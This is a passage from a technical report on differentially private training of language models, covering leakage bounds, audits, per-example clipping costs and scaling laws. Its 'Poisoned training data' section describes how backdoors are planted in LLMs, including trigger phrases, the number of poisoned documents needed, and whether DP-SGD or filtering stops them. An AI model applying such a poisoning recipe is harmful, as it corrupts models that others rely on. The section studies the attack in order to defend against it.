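The table applies this to three secrets, with δ fixed at VaultGemma's value. It assumes that every PIN and every ten-digit number is equally likely, and that the passage has 3 bits of unpredictable content per token.

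| Secret | Chance by guessing | Limit at ε = 2 | Limit at ε = 8 | Limit at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit PIN | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,350 | 30% | none |
| Ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1.2 billion | 1 in 3.4 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| Passage of 50 tokens | 1 in 10^45 | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 9 billion |

The limit for the passage comes almost entirely from δ, so raising ε from 2 to 16 makes no visible difference. An ε of 16 gives almost no protection against membership inference and leaves the PIN exposed, but it still prevents verbatim extraction of a long passage that appears once. Attackers often know more than is assumed in the table, such as a phone number's area code, and each digit they know makes the limit ten times weaker.

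Experiments on images show the same gap. Balle and colleagues gave their attacker every training image except one. The attacker trained thousands of models, each with a different image in place of the missing one, and then trained another network to reconstruct the missing image from a model's parameters. The attack recovered handwritten digits from ordinary models but failed against models trained with DP, even at large values of ε that barely reduced accuracy. That failure alone is weak evidence for DP, since the attack also failed on ordinary models when the attacker did not know their random starting parameters.

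In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) tested a stronger attacker who sees the noisy gradient from every step. Their attack began to work at an ε between 100 and 1,000 on handwritten digits, and between 1,000 and 10,000 on the more complex images of CIFAR-10.

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, trained models with a much larger ε, of a billion or more. The table gives their results on three medical datasets. For the first two, the score is a correlation between predicted and true diagnoses. For the third, it measures how well the model outlines liver tumours. In all three, 100 is perfect.

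| Dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε of 10^9 or more | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, 1.3 million scans | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| HAM10000, 10,000 skin images | 15.6 | 37.5 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| MSD Liver, 131 CT scans | 1.0 | 3.0 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

On the two small datasets, a conventional ε ruins the model, while the enormous ε causes no measurable loss in performance. Ziller and colleagues then ran a reconstruction attack in which the attacker could tamper with the model's design but knew nothing about the content of the images. The attack recovered every image from the models trained without DP and none from those trained with it. They conclude that training on sensitive data with no DP at all is negligent.

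The experiment supports adding a little noise rather than none. It doesn't show that the data are safe, because the proven upper limit on reconstruction success at these values of ε is 100%, and a better-informed attacker might succeed. A CT scan also contains millions of bits, so the result is weak evidence about whether something as short as a phone number in an email is protected.

Bourne and Allison prove lower bounds on an attacker's error for the range in between. They compare it with the error of the best guess someone could make knowing only the population, which for a set of face photographs is the average face. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, any attack on their model at ε = 16 has an average error at least 51% as large as that guess's. The model's accuracy was 96.1%, about one percentage point lower than without private training. At ε = 8 the lower bound was between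 68% and 75% on all four image datasets they tried. These are averages over the population, so an attacker may recover some photographs much more accurately.

### Repeated and related records

These limits apply to one record. If the same text fills k records, removing it means removing all k, and each removal can change the probabilities by a factor of up to e^ε. The guarantee for the whole group, called group privacy, therefore has an ε of k × ε. The allowance also grows, from δ to δ × (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

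Google's training mixture for VaultGemma could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources supplied a document fewer than three times. For seven identical sequences, the limit is a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million, and δ rises to about 1 in 48,000. The limit for the four-digit PIN in the table above weakens from 1 in 1,350 to 1 in 25 with three copies, and there is no limit with seven.

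Actual leakage probably grows more slowly than these figures do. Two copies seldom appear in the same VaultGemma batch, so seven copies behave much like one copy with seven times the sampling rate. Average leakage grows with the square of that rate, so seven copies leak about 49 times as much as one, or 0.08 bits. That is still very little, but a text with hundreds of copies would get no useful protection.

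This problem can arise even when records aren't identical. Cuff and Yu imagine a database of people who all have the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Its owner publishes the average answer with enough noise to hide any one person's contribution. In a large database that noise is tiny, so the published average reveals everyone's answer. This satisfies the definition because an attacker who already knew all the other answers would learn nothing new about the last one, even though an attacker who knew none of them would learn a full bit about each person. For the same reason, treating each letter as a record does little to hide a diagnosis that all twenty of a patient's letters mention.

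### Poisoned training data

Limiting each example's influence seems to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change the model's behaviour. One common aim is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger phrase. If a single planted example can barely affect the model, an attacker needs many.

A few hundred planted documents can be enough to change how a large model behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, without DP, on data that included documents with a trigger phrase followed by random tokens. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 such documents, but the attack failed with 100. The number needed hardly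 changed with scale, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the planted text made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

Group privacy gives no useful limit on the effect of 250 documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens, so they would fill about 410 of VaultGemma's sequences. At ε = 2 per sequence, the group's ε is 820 and the factor is about 10^356. Lowering the group's ε to 2 would require an ε of about 0.005 per sequence.

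The attack may still fail when the limit is useless, because clipping and noise may weaken a backdoor more than the theory can prove. *Amulet* (2025), a paper on a software library for testing how defences interact with different risks, tests this directly. The experimenters fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews. They inserted the trigger "cf" into some of the 67,349 training reviews and gave those reviews the same label. The table shows how often the trigger then produced that label on test reviews.

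| Poisoned reviews | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | about 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD stopped the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned reviews, weakened it when there were 673, and had no effect when there were 3,367. The private models were about 94% accurate on normal reviews at ε = 8 and 88–90% accurate at ε = 1, compared with 96% for ordinary training.

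*Amulet* links this pattern to group privacy, which also weakens as the group grows. But the theorem can't explain the success against 67 reviews, because even at ε = 1 it allows a factor of e^67, or about 10^29. Changing ε from 8 to 1 also made little difference. Clipping is a likelier explanation, since it stops a few unusual examples from dominating a step regardless of how much noise is added. An earlier paper, *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023), recounts a similar argument by Matthew Jagielski and Alina Oprea that DP itself is not a defence against poisoning, and that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from settings other than the noise. It also describes early tests in which DP-SGD gave some protection against other kinds of poisoning but did poorly against backdoors.

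ONION, a filter designed to block backdoor attacks, did better when there were many poisoned reviews. It deletes words that look out of place, and in the *Amulet* tests it held the attack's success rate to about 8% at every level of poisoning while lowering accuracy by about two points. The trigger in those tests, "cf", was easy to spot, and ONION might miss one made of ordinary words. Neither *Amulet* nor Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor on a model pretrained with DP, so it is still unknown whether 250 poisoned documents would be enough to plant one in a model like VaultGemma.

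### Measured leakage

A privacy audit puts a lower bound on ε. The auditor plants test examples, called canaries, in the training data and runs a membership inference attack on them. If the attack catches 2.7% of the canaries with a 1% false alarm rate, ε is at least about 1, because ln(2.7/1) is about 1. If the lower bound is higher than the ε in the developer's proof, the proof or the code has a mistake.

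Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, designed canaries that are easier to detect. Each is a normal passage followed by a token that is very unlikely there, ideally one that appears nowhere else in the data. Their attack checks only the probability the finished model gives to the canary. On a small language model fine-tuned without DP, it detected 49.6% of these canaries at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 4.2% of the random canaries used in earlier work. On a model with a proven ε of 4, their audit gave an ε of about 1.

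The model's true ε may be higher than 1. On a model with no privacy guarantee, the attack caught 49.6% with 1% false alarms, which by the same arithmetic shows an ε of only about 3.9. The weakness of the attack may therefore explain part of the gap between 1 and 4. Another part may be real, because the proof assumes an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, and Panda and colleagues used only the finished model.

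Two models with the same ε can also leak different amounts. Hayes and colleagues trained models for 100 steps at ε = 4 with different sampling rates, adjusting the noise to keep ε the same. The attacker had to pick the true training image from ten candidates, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. With 1% of the data in each batch, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time, and no attack could have exceeded 20%. With 99% of the data in each batch, these figures were 32% and 35%. The pair ε and δ describes one point on the curve of possible leaks, and two runs that agree at that point can differ elsewhere.

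The differences can be much larger in language models. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, fine-tuned models with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and kept only those that had learned the task well. One dataset contained profiles of invented authors, and the secret was each author's genre. At ε = 8, some versions of Llama-2-7b gave the right genre for more than 80% of the authors, while others did so for almost none. The spread widened with larger models, more data and higher ε.

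None of this breaks the guarantee, which sets only an upper limit on leakage. The limit was also loose here because the dataset contained several paraphrases of each profile, which spread one secret over several records. Hu and colleagues also shuffled their data while using an accountant that assumes Poisson subsampling, so the true ε may have been above 8.

Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates all tended to increase memorisation. Developers often choose such settings because they produce a better model at the same ε, but Hu and colleagues found that the improvement often came with more memorisation. A regulator who tests one model at ε = 8 and finds that it reveals little therefore can't safely approve every other model with an ε of 8 or less. The learning rate isn't part of the privacy calculation, so even a full account of the noise and sampling would not predict how much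 a model memorises. Developers also need to test the finished model, as Google did with VaultGemma, where it detected no memorisation.

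## What handling each example separately costs in memory and time

Ordinary training software never computes a separate gradient for each example, which DP-SGD needs for clipping. Early software for private training did, but it made training several times slower or ran out of memory on all but small models. Newer software avoids most of this slowdown and memory use because clipping requires only the length of each gradient, which can be computed without storing the gradient itself.

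### Why separate gradients are expensive

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers. For each token, a linear layer multiplies d numbers, called activations, by a d × p matrix of weights to produce p outputs. Training runs the examples forward through the layers to compute the loss. A backward pass, from the last layer to the first, then computes each layer's output gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each output changed slightly. The gradient for one weight is the activation it multiplies times the gradient of the output it feeds, summed over every token of every example.

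The hardware does this addition inside one large matrix multiplication. The result is a single d × p matrix regardless of the number of examples, so the gradient for each example is never stored separately in memory.

One way to get per-example gradients is to run a separate backward pass for each example, which underuses hardware built for large multiplications. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a small network that trained a thousand times more slowly with an early library of this kind. The other way is to store all the gradients, which takes B times the memory of one, where B is the number of examples the hardware processes at once. At 4 GB per gradient for a one-billion-parameter model, 32 examples need 128 GB. The A100, the graphics processor (GPU) used in most of the tests below, has 40 or 80 GB. With GPT-2 large,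 a model of 774 million parameters, two libraries could not fit even one example on a 24 GB GPU.

A training batch can be larger than memory can hold at once. The software can process a batch of thousands of examples in small pieces, sum the clipped gradients, and add the noise once at the end, which changes neither the privacy guarantee nor the model. But small pieces use the hardware less efficiently, and training is impossible if a single example doesn't fit in memory.

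### Clipping without storing the gradients

Fast gradient clipping, which Jaewoo Lee and Daniel Kifer introduced, computes each example's gradient separately for only one layer at a time. The software records the squared length of each of these gradients, discards the gradients and moves on to the next layer. Adding an example's squared lengths over all layers gives the squared length of its full gradient, which determines how much to scale that gradient down. The software then multiplies each example's loss by its scaling factor and runs a second, ordinary backward pass on the sum of the scaled losses. Scaling a loss scales its gradient by the same factor, so this pass directly produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

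The extra memory holds B copies of the largest layer's gradient, or B × p × d numbers, instead of B copies of the whole model's gradient. In Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, the largest linear layers measure 8,192 × 2,048, which comes to 67 MB per example.

Ghost clipping, which Xuechen Li and colleagues developed for language models in 2021, finds the length without forming the gradient at all. Let a_t be a linear layer's activations for token t of one example, and g_t its output gradients. The example's gradient is a sum over tokens of matrices whose entry in row i and column j is a_t(i) × g_t(j). The squared length of a sum is the total of the dot products between all pairs of its terms. For tokens t and u, the dot product of the two matrices is the sum over all i and j of a_t(i) × g_t(j) × a_u(i) × g_u(j), which factors into (a_t · a_u) × (g_t · g_u). Therefore

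squared length = Σ_t Σ_u (a_t · a_u) × (g_t · g_u).

Suppose an example has two tokens, with activations (1, 0) and (1, 1) and output gradients (2, 1) and (0, 1). Its gradient is a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 1), so the squared length is 4 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 9. In the formula, the first token paired with itself gives 1 × 5, the second paired with itself gives 2 × 1, and the mixed pair gives 1 × 1 and counts twice. The total is also 9, so the gradient's length is 3.

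For sequences of S tokens, the formula needs two S × S tables per example, or 2 × B × S² numbers for a batch of B examples. It takes less memory than fast gradient clipping if 2 × S² is smaller than p × d. For the Llama layer, this is true for sequences of up to about 2,900 tokens.

Ghost clipping still needs two backward passes. Bu and colleagues count the work on a linear layer in units of 2 × B × S × p × d operations. Ordinary training takes three units, one each for the forward pass, the output gradients and the weight gradients. Ghost clipping computes both kinds of gradient twice, so it takes five units plus the work of computing the tables. Their own method, book-keeping, reduces this to three units. It keeps the output gradients from the first pass instead of computing them again, and it skips the weight gradients in that pass because the unclipped ones aren't needed. A hybrid version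 finds the gradient's length in whichever way takes less memory for each layer, so its memory formula is the smaller of 2 × B × S² and B × p × d.

On GPT-2 large, book-keeping used less than 1% more memory than ordinary training and ran at 83% of its speed. Based on the operation count, it should have run at 97%, and Bu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the way their code hooks into PyTorch, the standard training library.

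Ghost clipping can fail when two layers share weights. Many language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to score possible next tokens, a design called weight tying. The gradient of the shared matrix is the sum of two parts, one from each use. If the parts have lengths 3 and 4, the sum can have any length from 1 to 7, but adding the squared lengths layer by layer and taking the square root always gives 5. An example whose gradient has length 7 would get too little clipping, and the noise might not hide its influence.

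El Mais, Chehab and colleagues (2026), in *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings*, corrected the length exactly, but training DistilGPT2, an 82-million-parameter model, then took 877 minutes instead of 110. They know of no way to compute the missing term without forming the gradients. But both parts are sums over tokens of the kind used above, so the pair formula should give that term, and the slowdown may be avoidable. Giving the two layers separate matrices also solves the problem. Ghost clipping then reduced peak memory from 14.3 to 4.7 GB for DistilGPT2 and from 19.0 to 6.8 GB for GPT-2. Accuracy on film reviews at ε = 3 was about three points higher than with tied weights, although untying made no difference in ordinary training.

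### Estimating the length

The tables in ghost clipping grow with the square of the sequence length, which matters now that some models read 100,000 tokens or more at once. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, a paper mostly from Meta, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of each example's gradient instead. Their method multiplies each token's p output gradients by a random matrix to get k mixtures, with k = 32 in most tests. It then forms a d × k matrix instead of the full d × p gradient. With the right scaling, the small matrix's squared length equals the gradient's squared length on average.

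In simulations with k = 32, the estimate of the gradient's length was off by about 20%, whatever the size of the layer. When the estimate is too low, the clipped gradient is longer than the limit, so the privacy accountant has to allow for such errors and the developer has to add more noise. At ε = 0.7, this raised the noise multiplier from 4.07 to 4.35. At ε = 2, reducing k from 32 to 8 raised the noise multiplier from 1.8 to 3.2 and lowered accuracy on a news classification task from 95% to 88%.

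The table compares the extra memory each method needs for one example, at four bytes per number. The first row covers a whole model with M = one billion parameters, and the others cover the 8,192 × 2,048 layer.

| Method | Numbers stored for B examples | 1,024 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store every gradient | B × M | 4 GB | 4 GB |
| Fast gradient clipping | B × p × d | 67 MB | 67 MB |
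| Ghost clipping | 2 × B × S² | 8 MB | 80 GB |
| Book-keeping (hybrid) | smaller of the two above | 8 MB | 67 MB |
| Randomised clipping, k = 32 | B × k × S + p × k | 1 MB | 14 MB |

Book-keeping also has to hold every layer's output gradients until the end of the backward pass, which the table leaves out.

Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on sequences of 4,096 tokens. At ε = 2 and ε = 9, randomised clipping did about as well as exact clipping on classification, summarisation and question answering. They report up to 40% less memory and half the compute on the largest layer. The memory figure is the reduction in peak use on that layer compared with fast gradient clipping, not the saving for the whole model.

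The memory saving should shrink for longer sequences. At 100,000 tokens, the layer's ordinary activations and output gradients already take about 4 GB per example, so avoiding the 67 MB that fast gradient clipping needs saves less than 2%. The compute saving doesn't shrink, because the work of finding the gradient's length grows in proportion to the number of tokens in both methods. Ullah and colleagues cut that work by 98% on the largest layer. But by the operation count above, it is only about a fifth of what fast gradient clipping does on a layer, so a whole training step probably gets much less than twice as fast.

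### Measured slowdowns

Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues at the University of Helsinki and Nvidia compared these methods on equal terms in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (2024). They used Poisson subsampling throughout, whereas several earlier speed tests had used fixed-size batches, which the usual privacy proof doesn't cover. They fine-tuned all the parameters of image classifiers, using both vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, and ResNets, an older kind of network.

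When Opacus stored every gradient, throughput (examples processed per second) was 2.6 to 3.2 times lower than in ordinary training for vision transformers and 4 to 8 times lower for ResNets. Making a ResNet wider slowed private training much more than making it deeper. The researchers also timed each part of a training step on equal-sized pieces of a batch. The backward pass took 681 milliseconds in private training and 164 in ordinary training, which accounts for more than 80% of the added time. The rest came mainly from the optimiser step, the clipping and a slower forward pass.

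Memory also limited Opacus to processing 35 images at once when training an 87-million-parameter vision transformer on a 40 GB A100, compared with 268 for ordinary training. Ghost clipping raised the limit to 257. Book-keeping allowed fewer, 209, because it stores the output gradients. Both methods roughly halved the slowdown, and book-keeping was slightly faster than ghost clipping.

The fastest private version used JAX, Google's library for compiling training code into optimised programs. Poisson batches vary in size, and each new size normally forces JAX to compile the program again. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues avoided this by always processing pieces of the same size and setting the gradients of surplus examples to zero. Throughput was about 1.2 times lower than in ordinary training, but the ordinary training ran in PyTorch, so that figure reflects both the slowdown from private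 training and the difference between the two libraries.

They also tried TF32, a less precise number format that speeds up multiplication on the A100. It helped private training most on medium-sized models and had almost no effect on accuracy. Its effect on privacy is less clear. The privacy proofs assume exact real numbers, but rounding the noise can leak a little private information, and coarser formats may make this worse.

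### Models split over many chips

When a model fits on one chip, using more chips is simple. In data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different examples. It clips each example's gradient and adds up the results, and the chips exchange only these sums.

Private training with Opacus scaled better than ordinary training, reaching 69.2% of the ideal throughput on 80 GPUs, compared with 53.3%. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues explain that private training is slower, so its GPUs exchange sums less often and overload the network less. At these rates, private training that is three times slower on one GPU would be about 2.3 times slower on 80. Faster private software would lose some of this advantage.

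Larger models don't fit on one chip. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few consecutive layers, and small groups of examples pass through the chips in turn, which keeps all the chips busy. Each example's gradient is then spread across all the chips, and no chip can clip its part until it receives the length of the whole gradient. Sending the lengths takes little communication, since each is one number, but waiting for them disrupts the schedule. A chip has to hold its unclipped gradients and sit idle, move them to slower memory, or discard and recompute them.

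He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping*, kept chips from having to wait for each other by using per-device clipping, in which each chip clips its part of an example's gradient to a separate limit. If there are K chips and each one's limit is C/√K, the whole clipped gradient still has a length of at most C, so it needs no more noise. The drawback is that a gradient that falls mostly on one chip is clipped more than it would be with a single limit.

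This let them fine-tune the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to summarise chat conversations, using fewer than 15,000 training examples. The table gives ROUGE-L scores, which measure overlap with human-written summaries. GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, fitted on one device and used ordinary clipping.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 25.3 | 29.9 | 39.4 |
| GPT-3 | 41.3 | 42.0 | 45.9 |

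GPT-3 fine-tuned privately with ε = 1 beat GPT-2 XL without privacy. It also beat GPT-3 with four worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, which scored 34.2. But the researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so each example's gradient was tiny compared with the model. The result shows that private fine-tuning can work on a model split over many chips, but it is weak evidence about training all 175 billion parameters.

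Clipping each layer separately also helps on a single chip, because the software can clip a layer's gradients as soon as the backward pass reaches it, without a second pass. In a GPT-2 test by He and colleagues, this used no more memory than ordinary training and reduced throughput by less than 15%. But fixing each layer's limit lowered an image classifier's accuracy at ε = 8 to 67.8%, from 73.9% with a single limit for the whole gradient. The relative sizes of the layers' gradients change during training, so limits that suit the early steps become unsuitable later. Adjusting the limits during training removed the accuracy loss, but used 1% to 10% of the privacy budget to measure how many gradients each limit clipped.

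*FlashDP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made per-layer clipping faster by merging its steps into a single GPU operation, which halves the data moved in and out of the GPU's main memory. With this method, pretraining a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on four A100s ran at 90% of the throughput of ordinary training and used no extra memory. The method was as accurate as standard per-layer clipping, which can be less accurate than clipping the whole gradient.

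### Training methods that mix examples

DP-SGD's proof assumes that removing an example takes one clipped gradient out of the sum and leaves the others unchanged. If the removed example affected the gradients of a thousand others, each of those could change by up to twice the clipping limit, but the noise is only enough to hide a total change of one clipping limit. Batch normalisation breaks the assumption because it rescales each example's activations using averages over the whole batch. He et al. followed earlier work in replacing it with group normalisation, which uses only each example's own activations.

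Examples are harder to handle separately in mixture-of-experts models. Each sparse layer in these models contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalises the router for sending too many tokens to the same experts. This loss depends on how the router distributes the whole batch's tokens, so each example's gradient depends on the other examples in the batch.

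*Differentially Private Training of Mixture of Experts Models* (2024) describes the first private training of such models, by fine-tuning pretrained ones. Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, point out that this work treated the model as one dense network, applying the same clipping limit to the experts as to the layers that see every example. They freeze the router, drop the load-balancing loss and assign each example to a single expert in the layer they train. Removing an example then changes only one expert's sum, so updating every expert uses no more of the privacy budget than updating one. The number of examples each expert receives is private, so the software divides each sum by the expected number instead. Accuracy was up to 3.24 points higher than with earlier methods.

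Freezing the router works for fine-tuning because the router has already learned where to send tokens. In pretraining the router starts out untrained, so a developer can't freeze it. The developer could instead replace the load-balancing loss with a noisy measurement of each expert's load, and count that measurement against the privacy budget. He and colleagues do the same kind of thing when they adjust their clipping limits.

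Reinforcement learning can also mix gradients, but the fix is simpler. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. The training software then scores each attempt by subtracting the problem's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the spread of the rewards. If the software clips the gradients of eight attempts separately, removing the problem can change the sum of the gradients by eight times the clipping limit.

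Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, combine all attempts at a problem into one gradient and clip it once. Each attempt's score depends only on attempts at the same problem, so the usual privacy proof applies, with the problem and its reference answer as the privacy unit. As far as they know, this is the first DP guarantee for this kind of training. A method that scored attempts against the average for the whole batch would mix examples.

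Zhao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA at ε = 8. It kept 85% of the improvement from non-private training on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, it kept only 45%. To check that the rewards caused the gains, they repeated the private training with every reward set to zero, and accuracy on the two math tests barely changed from its starting level.

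### Whether this overhead is still the main obstacle

For models that fit on a few chips, the best methods of handling each example separately run at roughly 80–90% of ordinary training speed and use little or no extra memory. McKenna and colleagues also argue that clipping and noise add little arithmetic to a large run. Scaling one example's gradient takes a few operations per parameter, while computing that gradient from a 512-token sequence takes about 3,000 per parameter, and noise is added only once per batch.

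There is less evidence for the largest models. McKenna and colleagues used only data parallelism and say that private training with other kinds of parallelism needs more study. The largest model in these tests to have all its weights trained privately had 13 billion parameters, and none of the methods here covers pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with its usual load-balancing loss. A frontier developer would therefore face substantial engineering work and a slowdown that nobody has measured. But a twofold slowdown would probably matter less than the very large batches that private training needs.

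## How much more compute and data private training needs

DP-SGD adds noise to every entry of the gradient, so a model with more parameters receives more noise in total. The useful part of the gradient doesn't grow with it, because clipping keeps its length within a fixed limit. Larger batches can offset the extra noise, but privacy stays the same only if the dataset grows too.

### Noise and model size

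With a clipping limit of 1, each entry of the average gradient gets noise with a standard deviation of σ/B, the noise-batch ratio. The squared length of the noise is the sum of the squares of M such entries, where M is the number of parameters, so the length is close to

(σ / B) × √M.

The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. The table compares this with the noise for σ = 0.61. Google used this σ and the batch size of 518,000 for VaultGemma.

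| Parameters | Examples per batch | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,024 | 19 |
| 1 billion | 518,000 | 0.037 |
| 1 trillion | 518,000 | 1.2 |
| 1 trillion | 16.4 million | 0.037 |

A batch of 1,024 examples is reasonable in ordinary training, but in private training the noise would be much larger than the gradient. Going from a billion parameters to a trillion multiplies the noise by √1,000, so the batch has to be about 32 times larger to compensate. The dataset has to grow by the same factor. Otherwise each example would appear in batches more often, and the developer would need a larger σ for the same ε.

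This is only a rough guide. The average gradient is usually much shorter than 1 because the gradients of different examples partly cancel, which makes the noise matter more. But the noise is independent at every step, while the useful part of the gradient tends to persist. If the gradient keeps its direction for 100 steps, it adds up to 100 times its single-step size, while the noise adds up to only 10 times its own. Training can therefore succeed even when the noise is longer than the gradient at each step.

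The guide also treats all directions as equally important. Noise is as likely to push the parameters one way as the opposite way, so on average it does harm only where the loss curves. For a plain gradient step with learning rate η, the average rise in loss caused by the noise is about

½ × η² × (σ / B)² × (sum of the curvatures in all M directions).

If the loss is nearly flat in most directions, adding parameters hardly increases that sum. For example, if only 10,000 of a billion directions matter, the relevant noise for a batch of 1,024 has a length of 0.06 instead of 19. The gradients of real networks tend to concentrate in relatively few directions, which helps explain why private training of large models works at all.

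McKenna and colleagues give some indirect evidence of how much this helps. In one formula fitted to their training runs, the loss added by a given noise-batch ratio grows with model size M as M^0.07. Making the model ten times larger would therefore increase that added loss by only about 17%, even though the length of the noise would more than triple.

### A lower bound for every private method

A better algorithm than DP-SGD might seem able to avoid the √M. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that in the worst case none can. Their result covers convex problems, in which the loss has a single valley and no separate local minima. They scale the problem so that the parameters lie within a ball of radius 1 and moving them by some distance changes the loss on any record by at most that distance. For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm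 with δ well below 1/N, there is a dataset of N records on which the algorithm's average loss is likely to exceed the best possible by at least a constant times

min(1, √M / (ε × N)).

With a billion parameters and ε = 2, √M/ε is about 16,000. Ignoring the unknown constant, the bound is at its maximum for 10,000 records, so the algorithm may learn almost nothing. The bound falls to about 0.016 for a million records and 0.000016 for a billion. To keep it steady, the number of records has to grow with the square root of the number of parameters, as in the rough guide above.

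The proof uses a dataset in which each record is a list of M values, each either +1/√M or −1/√M. The best parameters point in the direction of the average record, so training a good model amounts to publishing M averages of the same records. Earlier results limit how accurately a private algorithm can publish that many averages, and so they also limit how well it can train the model.

Bassily and colleagues also showed that noisy gradient descent, a close relative of DP-SGD, matches the bound apart from logarithmic factors. When the loss curves strongly in every direction, the bound drops to the square of √M/(ε × N), but the required number of records still grows with √M.

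The theorem rules out a method that avoids the √M factor on every dataset. In its worst-case dataset, each record affects all M parameters equally strongly, so noise in every direction matters. A language model's training records look nothing like this, and its loss is not convex, so the theorem doesn't predict how much performance a particular model will lose. Measuring that takes experiments.

### Fitting a scaling law

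A scaling law for private training has to include the privacy budget and the number of people in the data as well as the usual quantities. Measuring every combination directly would take far too much compute, because many use batches of hundreds of thousands of examples. McKenna and colleagues assumed that the loss depends only on the number of parameters, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. They could then train with batches of 1,024 examples and add the small amount of noise that would remain after averaging over a much larger batch.

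They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. BERT is an older kind of language model that fills in hidden words in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Each example was a sequence of 512 tokens from a collection of about 3.3 billion words. They used 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the one before, from 1 in 64 down to about 1 in 8 million, and also trained without noise. They tried three learning rates with noise, trained for 128,000 steps, and recorded the average loss every 100 steps.

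The raw losses were uneven, so they smoothed them with a rolling average. They then adjusted the curves so that the loss never rises with more steps or falls with more noise. To estimate the loss after more than 128,000 steps, they fitted the formula

L = E + A / T^α

to each curve, where T is the number of steps and E, A and α are fitted constants. Between the measured points they interpolated. The resulting scaling law is a large table, not a single equation. They did try equations, including the one with M^0.07, but chose the table for their main analysis because noise affects the loss in a complicated way.

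To use the table, a developer sets the compute, ε and number of people. The software lists the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use exactly that much compute. For each one, a privacy accountant gives the noise-batch ratio, and the table gives the predicted loss. The combination with the lowest predicted loss is the best use of the compute.

### Smaller models and far more text

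For the same amount of compute, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one. With data from 100 million people and 10^22 FLOP of compute, McKenna and colleagues found that the best size for a private model was about 100 million parameters. Without privacy, it would be about 10 billion. By the usual compute formula, the smaller model would process about 17 trillion tokens and the larger one about 170 billion.

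A common rule for ordinary training, from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that a good ratio is usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, and it can go higher when there is plenty of compute. These tokens include repeats of the same text, and most of them fill the large batches that average out the noise.

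Raising ε doesn't quickly bring the ratios back to those seen without noise. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, they were closer to the ratios at ε = 1 than to those without noise.

In ordinary training, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps needed, so total compute stays about the same, but only up to a fairly small size called the critical batch size. Beyond that size, extra examples add compute but do little to reduce the number of steps. Private training uses much larger batches because the extra examples still reduce the privacy noise.

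Choosing the settings badly can waste most of the compute. McKenna and colleagues took a dataset of ten million people and a budget of 10^19 FLOP, and compared three fixed configurations with the best one from their table:

| Model | Parameters | Steps | Examples per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertLarge | 335 million | 7,500 | 1,295 |
| BertMedium | 41 million | 5,000 | 15,879 |
| BertTiny | 4.5 million | 2,500 | 283,061 |

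BertLarge is close to what the ordinary rule recommends, and it did very badly at most values of ε. BertTiny is what an expert in private training might pick. Over the usual range of ε, the best settings needed 2 × 10^18 FLOP to match the best of the three, which is a fifth of the compute it used, and less than a hundredth of what BertLarge needed. These savings are relative to poorly planned private training, so they don't reduce the compute to what ordinary training needs.

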